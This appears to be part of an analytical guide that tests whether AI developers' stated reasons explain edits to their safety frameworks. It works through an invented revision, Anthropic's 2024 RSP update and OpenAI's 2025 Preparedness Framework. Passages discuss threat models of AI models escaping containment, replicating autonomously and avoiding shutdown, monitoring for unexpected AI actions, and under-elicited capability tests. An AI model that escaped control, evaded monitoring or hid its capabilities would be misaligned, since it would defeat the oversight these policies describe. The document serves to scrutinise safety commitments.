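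If a developer says it loosened a safeguard because of competitors' conduct, we would expect a conditional clause, which applies while rivals behave in a certain way and lapses when they stop. OpenAI's version 2 has a clause about rivals' releases. A loosening that is permanent, or that takes effect before any rival has acted, goes further than this reason supports. A narrower edit would let the developer relax only the safeguard that rivals lack, and require it to announce when it was doing so. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for the argument that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But they also point out that when developers measure risk against one another, a lower standard at one company lowers the baseline for the rest. If two companies each relaxed a safeguard because the other had,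 both exceptions might last indefinitely.

Readers can test other reasons in the same way. For example, if a developer revised a policy to align with a law, the edits should go as far as the law requires and no further.

### Four results

Each edit on the list then gets one of four results. These are this reference's own working labels, not established terms.

- "Explained" means that the developer gave a reason for the edit, or for a class that clearly contains it, and the reason predicts an edit of this kind and size.
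- "Partly explained" means that the reason predicts a narrower edit than the one the developer made.
- "Contradicted" means that the reason predicts something incompatible with the edit, such as more definite words where the new clause is vaguer.
- "Unexplained" means that the developer gave no reason for the edit, or gave one that has no bearing on it.

If the developer gives several reasons for one edit, the reader tests each separately and then checks whether together they explain the whole edit. If one reason explains the edit and another contradicts it, the edit counts as explained, with a note about the reason that failed. An edit with no stated reason normally counts as unexplained, unless it contradicts a claim about the whole revision.

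These labels don't show whether an edit was a good idea. Roberts noted that the Court had not held the census decision itself invalid, only that the government owed a better explanation. Similarly, a developer may improve its safety framework without explaining the edit, or explain a bad edit well.

### An invented revision with ten edits

The developer, its clauses and its account are all invented. The third column contains everything the developer published about each edit.

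| Old clause | New clause | Developer's account | Disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test regularly during training | Test every four weeks during training | "For clarity, 'regularly' is now 'every four weeks'" | Yes | Explained |
| The bioweapons threshold is a doubling of novices' success rate | The threshold is a substantial increase in novices' success rate | "Clarified the bioweapons threshold" | Partly | Contradicted |
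| Run test suite A for bioweapons capability before release | Run suite A, or one at least as sensitive, before release | "Allowed substitutes for suite A, because test suites date quickly" | Yes | Explained |
| Run test suite B for cyberattack capability before release | Test for cyberattack capability before release where appropriate | "Dropped suite B and made cyberattack testing discretionary, because test suites date quickly" | Yes | Partly explained |
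| Give outside reviewers five days to comment | Give outside reviewers ten days to comment | "Extended review from five days to ten, after reviewers twice ran out of time" | Yes | Explained |
| Publish test results on the day of release | Removed | "Stopped publishing test results, after preparing them delayed two releases" | Yes | Partly explained |
| Test for radiological weapons capability | Removed | "Removed radiological weapons, to focus on risks that could kill thousands" | Yes | Contradicted |
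| Hold back any model that lacks the required safeguards | The same, except while a rival offers a comparable model without them | "Added an exception that lasts while a rival offers a comparable model without these safeguards, because holding back alone would not reduce the risk" | Yes | Explained |
| Two executives approve access to the model's weights | One executive approves access to the model's weights | "Reduced the approvals needed for access to weights from two to one" | Yes | Unexplained |
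| Brief the board every quarter | Brief the board every year | Nothing | No | Unexplained |

The developer fully disclosed eight of the ten edits but explained only four of them. The difference is clearest in the edit on access to weights, where readers of the changelog learn which commitment changed, by how much and in which direction, but not why. Meta's changelog line about high-risk models is a real example of a change disclosed without a reason.

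Suppose the developer had added that the second executive was sometimes unreachable in an emergency. The result would become "partly explained", because an emergency exception would have solved that problem, but the developer also removed the second approval on ordinary days.

Asking whether a narrower edit would have been enough also distinguishes the two edits to test suites. The developer gave the same reason for both, that suites become outdated quickly. That reason supports letting the developer choose the suite, which is all the edit to the bioweapons clause did. The edit to the cyberattack clause also let the developer skip the test, and an outdated suite is no reason to skip testing. Similarly, the delays to two releases support publishing the results a few weeks later, but not ending publication.

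The result for radiological weapons depends on whether the old framework included an estimate that a radiological attack could kill thousands of people, which the table does not show. If it did, the commitment should have stayed under the developer's own criterion. Without such an estimate, the reader would have to argue about how deadly these attacks are, and "contradicted" would be too strong.

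The exception for rivals' models counts as explained because the developer gave a reason for it and the exception lapses when that reason no longer applies. Some readers will still dislike the exception because it could allow the release of a model without the safeguards it needs. Someone who thinks the reason is bad should argue against it directly.

### Reasons that fit almost anything

The main objection to this test is that broad reasons pass it too easily. Almost any loosening gives a developer more flexibility, so "flexibility" seems to fit every weakened clause. "Lessons from experience" fits nearly as many if the developer never has to name the lesson. A company could offer an explanation for every edit by citing one of these phrases.

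The objection is right about how little such a fit is worth. A fit is evidence for a reason only to the extent that the edit was more likely if the reason was at work than if something else was. In symbols, its weight is the ratio

P(edit | the stated reason) / P(edit | some other reason).

Suppose a developer seeking flexibility would make a certain testing clause optional 60% of the time, and a developer cutting costs would also do so 60% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so the edit is no evidence for either motive. Now suppose the developer instead allows other tests but keeps the deadline and the required sensitivity. If a developer seeking flexibility would do this 40% of the time and one cutting costs only 10%, the ratio is 4, which favors flexibility. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones, but they illustrate that an edit that fits the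 stated reason is stronger evidence for it when a different reason would have been less likely to produce that edit.

This is why flexibility has a narrow meaning in this test, where the method changes but the outcome is kept. A developer might reply that it wanted discretion over the outcome too. That may be its honest aim, but it doesn't explain the edit, because saying that a clause was made optional to allow discretion only restates the change. The developer would have to say why it needed the discretion, and a reader could then test that reason.

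Scientific uncertainty, another broad reason, was at issue in the seatbelt case. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainty, if the record supports this and the agency explains it reasonably. But it was not enough to "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". The agency would generally also have to justify rescinding the rule without first looking for more evidence. Four of the nine justices dissented on the detachable belts because they thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model". Yet all nine agreed that the agency should have explained why it also gave up airbags and nondetachable belts. People may well disagree about whether a broad reason is good enough, but find it easier to agree that it doesn't cover part of an edit. For a safety framework, it is therefore usually more productive to argue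 about the narrower edit.

A reader can also compare edits with one another. If test suites do go out of date quickly, suites for other risks should too. A developer that loosens only the suites its recent models had trouble passing needs another reason for choosing those. One edit rarely provides enough evidence for this check, but a revision with thirty or forty material changes often does.

Broad reasons are not a sign of bad faith. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using frameworks to help companies learn about managing risk and using them to help outsiders hold companies to account. They cite an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, and flexible wording may suit learning, especially while nobody knows which practices will work. But even when a developer is sincere about needing flexibility, such wording makes accountability harder, because outsiders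 can no longer predict what the company will do or check whether it did it.

For every edit marked "explained", it helps to record a different edit to the same clause that the stated reason would not have explained. In the invented revision, the developer changed "regularly" to "every four weeks" and gave clarity as the reason. Clarity would not have explained a change to "as appropriate", which is no clearer than "regularly". If the reader can't think of such an edit, the reason has not really been tested, and "explained" means only that the reason is compatible with the edit.

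## Anthropic's October 2024 revision: flexibility and lessons learned

On 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of the RSP, which was about thirteen months old, with version 2.0. It gave its reasons in three places. The changelog at the end of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives a reason for most of its entries. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a post from the same day, gives two lessons from the first year: the policy needed more flexibility, and the company needed to track its compliance better. A note headed "Learning from Experience" on the version page describes where Anthropic had fallen short of version 1.0.

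Anthropic published no redline, but it still links version 1.0 from its version page, so anyone can compare the two texts. Because the terminology changed, someone who searches the new text for the old terms will miss many of the corresponding passages. In version 1.0, Anthropic used "ASL-3" both for a set of safeguards and for the models that needed them, and called the measures against theft and escape "containment". Version 2.0 uses "ASL-3" only for the safeguards and replaces "containment" with a "Security Standard".

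In the announcement, Anthropic also writes that it maintains its "core commitment" not to train or deploy models without measures that keep risks acceptable. Version 1.0 has a similar promise, to pause training or delay deployment whenever the company could not meet the safety procedures for a model's level, so the claim is fair if we look only at the promise itself. But the revision changed three things the promise depends on in both versions: which tests Anthropic runs, which results call for stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards have to achieve.

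### The main edits

The last column uses the four labels from the previous section. The table is a selection, so its proportions don't measure anything.

| Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models "every 3 months" | Evaluate after "six months' worth" of improvements | The three-month schedule put frequency ahead of quality | Partly explained |
| Keep a 6x "safety buffer" between the tests and the danger level | Make "informal forecasts" of future results | The science can't yet support a precise buffer | Partly explained |
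| Count abilities reachable for "less than 1% of the total training cost" | Match the resources of "realistic attackers" | Specific methods go out of date | Partly explained |
| Run prespecified tests, with board approval for changes | Make an "affirmative case" that the model is far enough below the threshold | The best tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance | Explained |
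| "Early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" require ASL-3 | Similar abilities are a checkpoint that prompts more testing | These abilities would not need ASL-3 | Partly explained |
| Experts must "fail to elicit" seriously dangerous help from an ASL-3 model | Attackers must be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" it | Room to adapt safeguards as understanding improves | Partly explained |
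| States cannot steal ASL-3 weights "without significant expense" | State programs that "specifically target us" are out of scope | "Clarified" the threat models | Contradicted |
| ASL-2 security includes monitoring for distillation attacks | Removed | ASL-2 models have not reached harmful thresholds | Partly explained |
| Anthropic may loosen the policy in an "extreme emergency" | It may lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them | None | Unexplained |
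| ASL-3 covers any ability that greatly raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, including cyberattacks | Cyberattack ability has no threshold, only "ongoing assessment" | None | Unexplained |
| "Containment" covers theft and a model that escapes | "Security" covers theft and compromise by malicious actors | None | Unexplained |

### The lapses Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic lists four lapses. It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the tasks that version 1.0 listed for testing autonomy without updating the policy. Some of its tests lacked standard techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

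The announcement post mentions the first three but not the fourth. Someone who read only the post would not learn that Anthropic had fallen short of the buffer requirement it was now dropping.

The list lets outsiders test "lessons from experience" as a reason, because they can compare each specific lapse with an edit. The lapses were probably real, since companies have little incentive to invent such failures. The text of version 1.0 makes the second lapse easy to believe. Its main text sets the autonomy threshold at a 50% success rate on five tasks in an appendix, including building a fake copy of Anthropic's API (its interface for software developers) to steal access keys, and writing a simple worm that spreads to unprotected machines. But the appendix describes these tasks as examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change, so Anthropic could reasonably have thought that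 replacing them needed no policy update.

The third lapse is more contested. Anthropic wrote that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation", meaning tests that badly understate what a model can do, was low. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, disputed this in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He pointed out that Anthropic's report on testing Claude 3 had said the company expected it had substantially under-elicited the model. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied that under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was far enough below the thresholds for this not to matter much, which Stein-Perlman had already granted. Since both agreed that the under-elicitation was significant but mattered little in practice, Anthropic's statement that the risk of it was low seems too favorable to the company.

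After three of the four lapses, Anthropic relaxed the clause it had missed. It lengthened the interval and dropped the fixed tasks and the buffer. On the fourth, elicitation, it tightened its practice and began to track the gaps systematically. The relaxations could mean that version 1.0 contained unworkable rules, which would not be surprising in a first attempt, or that the company found it easier to change the rules than to meet them. Deciding between these explanations requires checking how far each relaxation went beyond what was needed to fix the problem.

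### How often to test, and with what margin

Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, and also after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute measures a model's progress as the computing power needed to achieve it by scaling alone. Version 2.0 keeps the fourfold threshold but lengthens the three-month interval to six months. According to the changelog, the old schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more thorough testing and better methods.

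A three-day overrun would justify a short grace period at most. Rushed testing is a better reason for a longer interval. It doesn't explain why the interval should be six months specifically, but Stein-Perlman thought that figure seemed fine for the time being. He objected to how the new clause applies the interval. Anthropic now "routinely" makes a preliminary assessment, and starts a comprehensive one only if the preliminary assessment finds a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. Stein-Perlman noted that if the routine checks came every two months, one could fall at five and a half months and the next at seven and a half. Anthropic aims to finish comprehensive testing within about a month of the six-month mark, so in this example the testing would start only after that target had passed.

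The Anthropic employee read the clause as a promise to test at least every six months, and Stein-Perlman agreed that this was surely the intention. Another commenter suggested that the point was to set a date for starting the tests instead of finishing them, which makes sense if nobody knows how long they will take. But Anthropic could have eased the time pressure and still written "at least every six months", as Stein-Perlman proposed. The stated reason explains neither the word "routinely" nor a change missing from the changelog. The fourfold rule in version 1.0 applied even during a training run, while in version 2.0 Anthropic only "plans" to track effective compute during pretraining.

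The buffer worked together with the fourfold interval. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Call that level D, so that the tests trigger at D/6. A model just below the trigger can grow fourfold before its next test, which takes it to just under

4 × D/6 = 2D/3.

It is then still a factor of 1.5 short of D. Version 2.0 keeps the factor of four but drops the factor of six, so the calculation no longer guarantees any margin. Instead, Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible ways of enhancing it, and to forecast informally how its test results will improve before the next round of testing.

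In the changelog, Anthropic says the science of evaluations isn't mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. That is believable, given the lapse in one domain, but uncertainty about the size of a safety margin is normally a reason for a larger one. Version 1.0 had named two options for riskier models, a more conservative buffer or a test at every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic discusses neither in the changelog. Its best reply, on the version page, is that capabilities currently improve fairly smoothly with scale, so rough predictions are good enough, though quantitative ones may become necessary later. This is a better reason to suspend the buffer than to delete it.

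The 1% rule is a different kind of clause, although it appears in the same changelog entry. Version 1.0 treated a model as dangerous if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with further work costing less than 1% of the original training. This protected against people stealing a model and improving it. Version 2.0 instead requires researchers to have enough resources to match what realistic attackers could do. This may well be the better standard, since 1% of a very expensive training run could be far more than a criminal group could spend, or less than a rich group could.

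However, the stated reason is that specific methods go out of date, and the old clause fixed only the budget. For methods, it referred to the best techniques Anthropic knew of "at the time". New methods could justify revising the minimum budget, perhaps because developers were starting to use more computing power after training, but not dropping it altogether. Version 2.0 does set a minimum for the work itself, requiring testers to fine-tune the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Stein-Perlman welcomed this detail.

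### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

Under version 1.0, if a model reached the trigger on a prespecified test and the stronger safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could conclude that the test had been too cautious, but then it had to build new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming.

Version 2.0 reverses this by having staff write a Capability Report arguing that the model is far enough below each threshold. The report has to cover the most likely routes to harm, tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the needed skills, and serious attempts to draw those skills out. If Anthropic can't make the case, it promises to act as though the model had passed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and if they decide to deploy, they share that decision with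 the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

The burden of proof is now heavier, because a lack of evidence counts against the model, but the board no longer has to approve a change of tests. In the changelog, Anthropic explains the first change by saying that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and the second by saying that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. A year of testing would plausibly reveal both problems.

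Anthropic could have made a narrower edit, setting the tests for each model shortly before training it, without involving the board. Version 2.0 partly does this by promising to publish plans for assessments and, where possible, to describe the results that would mean ASL-2 was no longer enough. The verdict "Explained" seems right, though it is a close call. The same reason would not have explained a change that let Anthropic deploy a model without making the case at all.

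Stein-Perlman worried about who judges the case. When a policy contains few fixed tests, the procedure for deciding matters much more, and he thought Anthropic's amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He would have preferred strong outside auditing.

Anthropic was frank about turning the autonomy threshold into a checkpoint. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it passed half of the autonomy tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. Under version 2.0, Anthropic does more testing once a model can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and it will "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 Security Standard by then. In the changelog, Anthropic states that the higher standard no longer applies automatically. It adds that the old threshold was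 meant to keep some limit in place while Anthropic learned more, and that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", would not require ASL-3.

Version 1.0 gives this some support by describing an ASL-3 model as unlikely to survive by itself in the real world. But the phrase "at the levels we initially considered" suggests a narrower edit, raising the level. Version 1.0's early sketch of ASL-4 already included a possible higher threshold, a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Version 2.0 has no threshold for autonomous replication at any level, and commits Anthropic only to considering additional thresholds once a model reaches the checkpoint. Anthropic also doesn't give the evidence that changed its mind.

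### Safeguards defined by their outcome

In the changelog, Anthropic says it replaced detailed measures for ASL-3 safeguards with overall standards to gain the flexibility to adapt as its understanding improved. If flexibility was the reason, the revision should have changed the measures but kept the required outcomes the same.

Several edits fit Anthropic's stated reason of flexibility, because they remove a specific number but keep the clause's purpose. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to keep records of an ASL-3 model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 requires it to identify and fix compromises of the system promptly, and mentions "any necessary retention of logs" only as an example of how to do so. Version 1.0 also called for newly found vulnerabilities to be fixed promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. Version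 2.0 requires a fix quick enough to stop the flaw from meaningfully helping an attacker.

A wish to adapt the safeguards doesn't explain the lower bar for red-teaming, in which testers attack them. Version 1.0 expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each topic and fail to get information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse". Under version 2.0, realistic attackers must be highly unlikely to "consistently" get information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm "relative to other available tools". Dropping the hours is a change of method, but safeguards that let an attacker succeed occasionally, or get significant but not great help, would have failed under the old wording and might pass under the new. The "other available tools" could also include a competitor's model.

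Anthropic had not yet had to apply any of these clauses because all its models were still at ASL-2. It had been preparing to, and the version page describes its non-binding plans, such as real-time classifiers and several tiers of access for different users. Stein-Perlman liked these plans and thought that a company unwilling to commit to specific measures should at least share what it plans to do.

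Stein-Perlman at first found the security half of the standard too vague and compared it to a list of themes. He changed his mind after another commenter replied that version 2.0 is more specific where it matters most, about which attackers Anthropic must defend against and how it must validate its defenses. He agreed that nobody knew which measures would be best and that committing to particular ones in advance would waste resources, but added that strong commitments of this more general kind require external auditing. One of the few numbers in the new standard is an expectation that 5–10% of employees will work on security or related areas. He noted that Anthropic had put the figure at around 8% that May, so this would not require much more.

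### Two entries headed "Clarified"

One changelog entry begins "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models". Part of it is a real clarification, because version 1.0 used the term "non-state attackers" and version 2.0 lists them, from activist hackers to corporate spies. Both versions exclude about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

The old text also required that states be unable to steal the weights of an ASL-3 model without significant expense. The new standard covers state programs only when they use broad, untargeted techniques, and excludes those that target Anthropic specifically. The policy's reason for the exclusion is that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to what such programs can already do. But neither the policy nor the changelog mentions that version 1.0 had offered some protection against them. The new clause is clearer,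 but it also requires less. Clarity can't explain the weaker requirement, so the result is "contradicted".

In the same entry, Anthropic says it "removed" a commitment under ASL-2 security to monitor for large-scale abuse such as distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a copy on them. Anthropic discloses this fully in the text, so only people who skim the headings would be misled. It also gives a separate reason, that models at ASL-2 have not reached harmful thresholds, although distillation "remains a concern for more capable models". Given this reason, we would expect Anthropic to move the protection up to ASL-3, but neither of the ASL-3 standards in version 2.0 mentions distillation. The stated reason therefore explains the commitment's removal from ASL-2 but not its absence from the rest of the policy.

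A second entry, "Clarified requirements for deployments with trusted users", has a similar problem. The edit widens a permission as well as clarifying it, though the entry makes this clear enough. Version 1.0 applied its ASL-3 deployment measures to both internal and external use, but in limited cases it let a select group of vetted users work with models that had dangerous capabilities. Version 2.0 more broadly allows internal users and sufficiently trusted outsiders to work with fewer safeguards, under a combination of access controls and monitoring.

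### What the changelog leaves out

Anthropic says the changelog describes "the most notable changes". In Version 2.0, it makes a broader promise to "record any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog. It is debatable whether this promise covered the revision that introduced it. Version 1.0 required Anthropic only to note updates in the document before they took effect.

The most important omission concerns the conditions for relaxing the policy, which were listed among the procedural commitments in Version 1.0, under "Update Process", but are in footnote 18 in Version 2.0.

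| | Emergency clause in version 1.0 | Footnote 18 in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | An "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk |
| Why loosening is acceptable | In the example, AI helps defend against the threat | Anthropic would add only a little to the risk |
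| Role of government | Anthropic acts only in consultation with authorities | Anthropic presses the US government to regulate |
| What the public learns | The case for loosening, as far as possible | That AI systems, including Anthropic's, pose the overall risk they do |

An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would probably not have counted as an emergency under the old clause. The footnote could allow Anthropic to lower its own safeguards in response to such a competitor, even before the competitor had passed the threshold. Anthropic would no longer have to consult a government first. The footnote also has no provision for restoring Anthropic's safeguards if the competitor improved its own.

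The justification changed as well. In a footnote to Version 1.0, Anthropic excludes other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It argues that other models posing a catastrophic risk doesn't make it acceptable for its own models to do so. Footnote 18 comes close to accepting the reasoning that the earlier footnote rejected. The new position is defensible, since a company that holds back alone may lose ground without making anyone safer, but the account should have explained this change of principle and doesn't.

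In the nearest changelog line, Anthropic states that it made "a number of changes" to its procedural commitments. The emergency clause was one of them, so a careful reader could have found it. By the test Zhu applies, this is partial disclosure at best, because the line doesn't show what changed or in which direction, and every example Anthropic gives is an addition.

Stein-Perlman printed the two passages one above the other. He thought the idea behind the footnote was fine but objected to the argument about small increments. He reasoned that if Anthropic were racing to stay ahead of a more reckless developer, it might be right to add a lot of risk itself, as long as the total fell. He wanted the policy to distinguish that case from one where a company is behind and trying to keep up. He also wanted a much blunter public admission, such as an estimate of how many deaths per year to expect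 from Anthropic's own conduct.

The changelog and the announcement also omit a change in how the policy treats cyberattacks. Under version 1.0, from 2023, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe by any means, and red-teaming had to cover cybersecurity "at a minimum". Version 2.0 has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research. It puts cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that need investigation, and testing for them may take place before or after deployment. Anthropic explains in the policy that it couldn't yet say what the cyber threshold should be, and that such abilities might also help defenders. Version 1.0 had no specific cyber threshold either, but its definition would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that enabled catastrophic cyberattacks. Under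 version 2.0, such a model might not need them. The changelog does describe the new AI research threshold, and the announcement describes both thresholds.

Containment did narrow to security, as Stein-Perlman observed. Version 1.0 defined containment risks as those that arise from merely possessing a powerful model, and one of its two examples was a model that escapes during internal use. Version 2.0 limits the definition to malicious actors. The immediate effect was small because most of the containment measures in version 1.0 were already about theft. Anthropic had judged that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to overcome even simple measures against stealing its own weights. One deployment measure in version 1.0 addressed the model's own behavior by requiring Anthropic to monitor internal logs for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Version 2.0 drops this wording.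 It mentions a system that subverts its operators' goals as an example of a future risk, and Anthropic expects a case about misaligned goals once a model reaches the AI research threshold.

Several smaller changes are also missing from the changelog or covered only by its line on procedural commitments:

- Anthropic had promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" in training. It now promises to prepare internal procedures for a pause and to set expectations with "internal stakeholders".
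- If a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance. The policy sets no time limit on these. If they aren't adequate, however, Anthropic must withdraw the model or delete its weights, which is stricter than the old clause.
- Version 1.0 defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 2.0 has no figures.
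- The Responsible Scaling Officer no longer has to report to the board and the Trust every quarter on how the policy is being carried out.
- Anthropic had said it would publish a fuller list of its ASL-2 security measures once a forthcoming RAND report on protecting model weights came out. The report appeared in May 2024 and, according to Stein-Perlman, the list never did. Version 2.0 doesn't repeat the promise.

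Anthropic also reworded its commitment to define ASL-4 evaluations in advance, which became more important in the next revision.

### What became stronger

The clearest addition is the new threshold for AI research. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic estimates that from 2018 to 2024, effective compute grew each year by a factor of 4.2 from computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from improvements after training, or about 35 in total. "Dramatic acceleration" means two years of such progress in one, which is growth by a factor of 35² = 1,225, rounded to 1,000. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this requires more than twice the research progress. If the computing power factor stays at 4.2 a year, the other two have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to reach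 the threshold.

Version 1.0 mentioned automated research only speculatively, as a possible sign of ASL-4, so the new threshold fills a gap. But it also replaces the autonomy trigger, which a much less capable model would have reached. Anyone who counts the new threshold as a strengthening should also count the checkpoint as a weakening.

The weapons threshold also became stricter in one way and possibly looser in another. Anthropic now compares a model with the online resources available in 2023, so the standard won't weaken as dangerous information spreads, as it could under version 1.0. But the new threshold covers help to people with a basic technical background, and may leave out help to more skilled attackers.

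Anthropic added several governance measures that the changelog describes, including Capability and Safeguards Reports, internal critique of both, input from outside experts and a public page for summaries. The changelog doesn't specifically mention three other additions: a promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards, a third-party review of procedural compliance about once a year, and a limit on non-disparagement agreements so that they can't stop staff from raising safety concerns. These omissions are some evidence against the idea that Anthropic hid only the unflattering changes, since the company would have been glad to advertise them.

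### SaferAI's criticism and Anthropic's case

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, was more critical than Stein-Perlman. In a comment quoted under Stein-Perlman's post, a member of the group called version 2.0 weaker and vaguer than the previous version. He argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with descriptions of what it hoped to detect or achieve, so outsiders had to trust the company. He had expected the policy to become more specific as Anthropic gained experience.

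A commenter in the same thread agreed that the autonomy threshold had become much higher, the deployment standard somewhat weaker, and the text vaguer overall. The commenter disagreed about the security standard, arguing that both versions were quite vague, though the exclusion of targeted state programs is hard to reconcile with that. The commenter also doubted that version 1.0 had ever been precise. Its seemingly exact 50% figure applied to tasks that Anthropic had called placeholders.

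This weakens SaferAI's comparison but not its point about the direction of the changes. Anthropic argues in the announcement and the changelog that exact rules written in 2023 had turned out to measure the wrong things. The company had used the three days past its deadline to improve its tests, and had replaced the listed tasks with a set it thought more accurate. Anthropic cites the structured safety arguments common in other high-risk industries as its model. Its case is fairly strong for testing, where it had a year of practice, but much weaker for the ASL-3 safeguards and the footnote on competitors, which nobody had yet had to use.

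Anthropic also wanted the policy to be "exportable", meaning that other companies could adopt it and regulators could learn from it. Stein-Perlman thought this goal conflicted with the new flexibility. Using what he called the LeCun test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, he considered whether it would be enough for other companies simply to adopt the policy. A policy that leaves most decisions to the judgment of two executives depends heavily on who they are. The annual outside review in version 2.0 does little to reduce that dependence, because it covers procedure and explicitly not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a Capability Report without having to judge whether its conclusion was right.

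## OpenAI's April 2025 revision: a focus on severe risks

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the almost sixteen-month-old beta version of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. The announcement promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, stronger requirements for safeguards, and clearer guidance on how OpenAI evaluates and governs its models. Four of the changelog's twelve items begin with the word "clarify". The framework also describes what had changed: OpenAI's models would soon need reliable safeguards, the company was releasing models more often, more labs were building similar ones, and OpenAI had learned from experience.

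OpenAI calls the twelve items "key changes", so it doesn't claim that the list is complete. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi advises readers not to rely on the list for that reason. The table, which is again a selection, compares version 2 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), using the same four labels as before.

| Beta | Version 2 | Stated reason | Result |
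|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion is a tracked category with four risk levels | Persuasion is outside the framework | It doesn't meet the criteria for severe risks | Partly explained |
| A model that can survive and replicate by itself is Critical | Replication is a research category with no threshold | The threat model isn't mature enough | Partly explained |
| Nuclear and radiological threats are tracked | Both are research categories | Outsiders can't fully study nuclear weapons without classified information | Partly explained |
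| Four levels: low, medium, high and critical | Two thresholds: High and Critical | Low and medium were "not operationally involved" | Explained |
| Deploy only models that score "medium" or below after mitigation | Deploy High models if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model was "flawed" | Partly explained |
| No exception for rivals' conduct | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones | The rival has already raised the risk to the world | Explained |
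| Test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Tailor testing to expected access, with fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | Tests should match what attackers could do | Partly explained |
| Test during training, including at each doubling of effective compute | Test before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it | "More frequent testing" | Contradicted |
| Fine-tuned models have no general exemption | Most models fine-tuned from one below High need no extra safety measures | None | Unexplained |
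| Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties test models if OpenAI thinks it warranted | None | Unexplained |
| Hold safety drills, at least yearly as a recommended minimum | No drills | Continuous red-teaming is more durable | Partly explained |
| Critical cyber ability covers "all software projects" | It covers "many hardened real-world critical systems" | None | Unexplained |

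### Whether the five criteria exclude persuasion

The beta tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
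- **Severe:** the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the same outcome at that scale or cost, or for that attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but doesn't say which criterion they fail. It refers to its definition of severe harm and argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where content came from.

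Severity alone doesn't explain the removal of persuasion well, because OpenAI's threshold for severe harm hardly changed. In the beta, OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or severe harm of "many individuals". It called its categories the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. OpenAI therefore seems to have believed in 2023 that persuasion could contribute to harm on roughly this scale. It may have had good reasons to change its mind, but it did not publish them.

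Whether persuasion meets the criteria also depends on how persuasive the model is. The beta compared a low-risk model to a poor article and a medium-risk one to an ordinary op-ed, and neither seems likely to cause a catastrophe. A High-risk model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical-risk one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, a capability OpenAI described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

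| Criterion | High persuasion | Critical persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably, if a swayed election could lead to mass harm | Yes, if such a model is possible at all |
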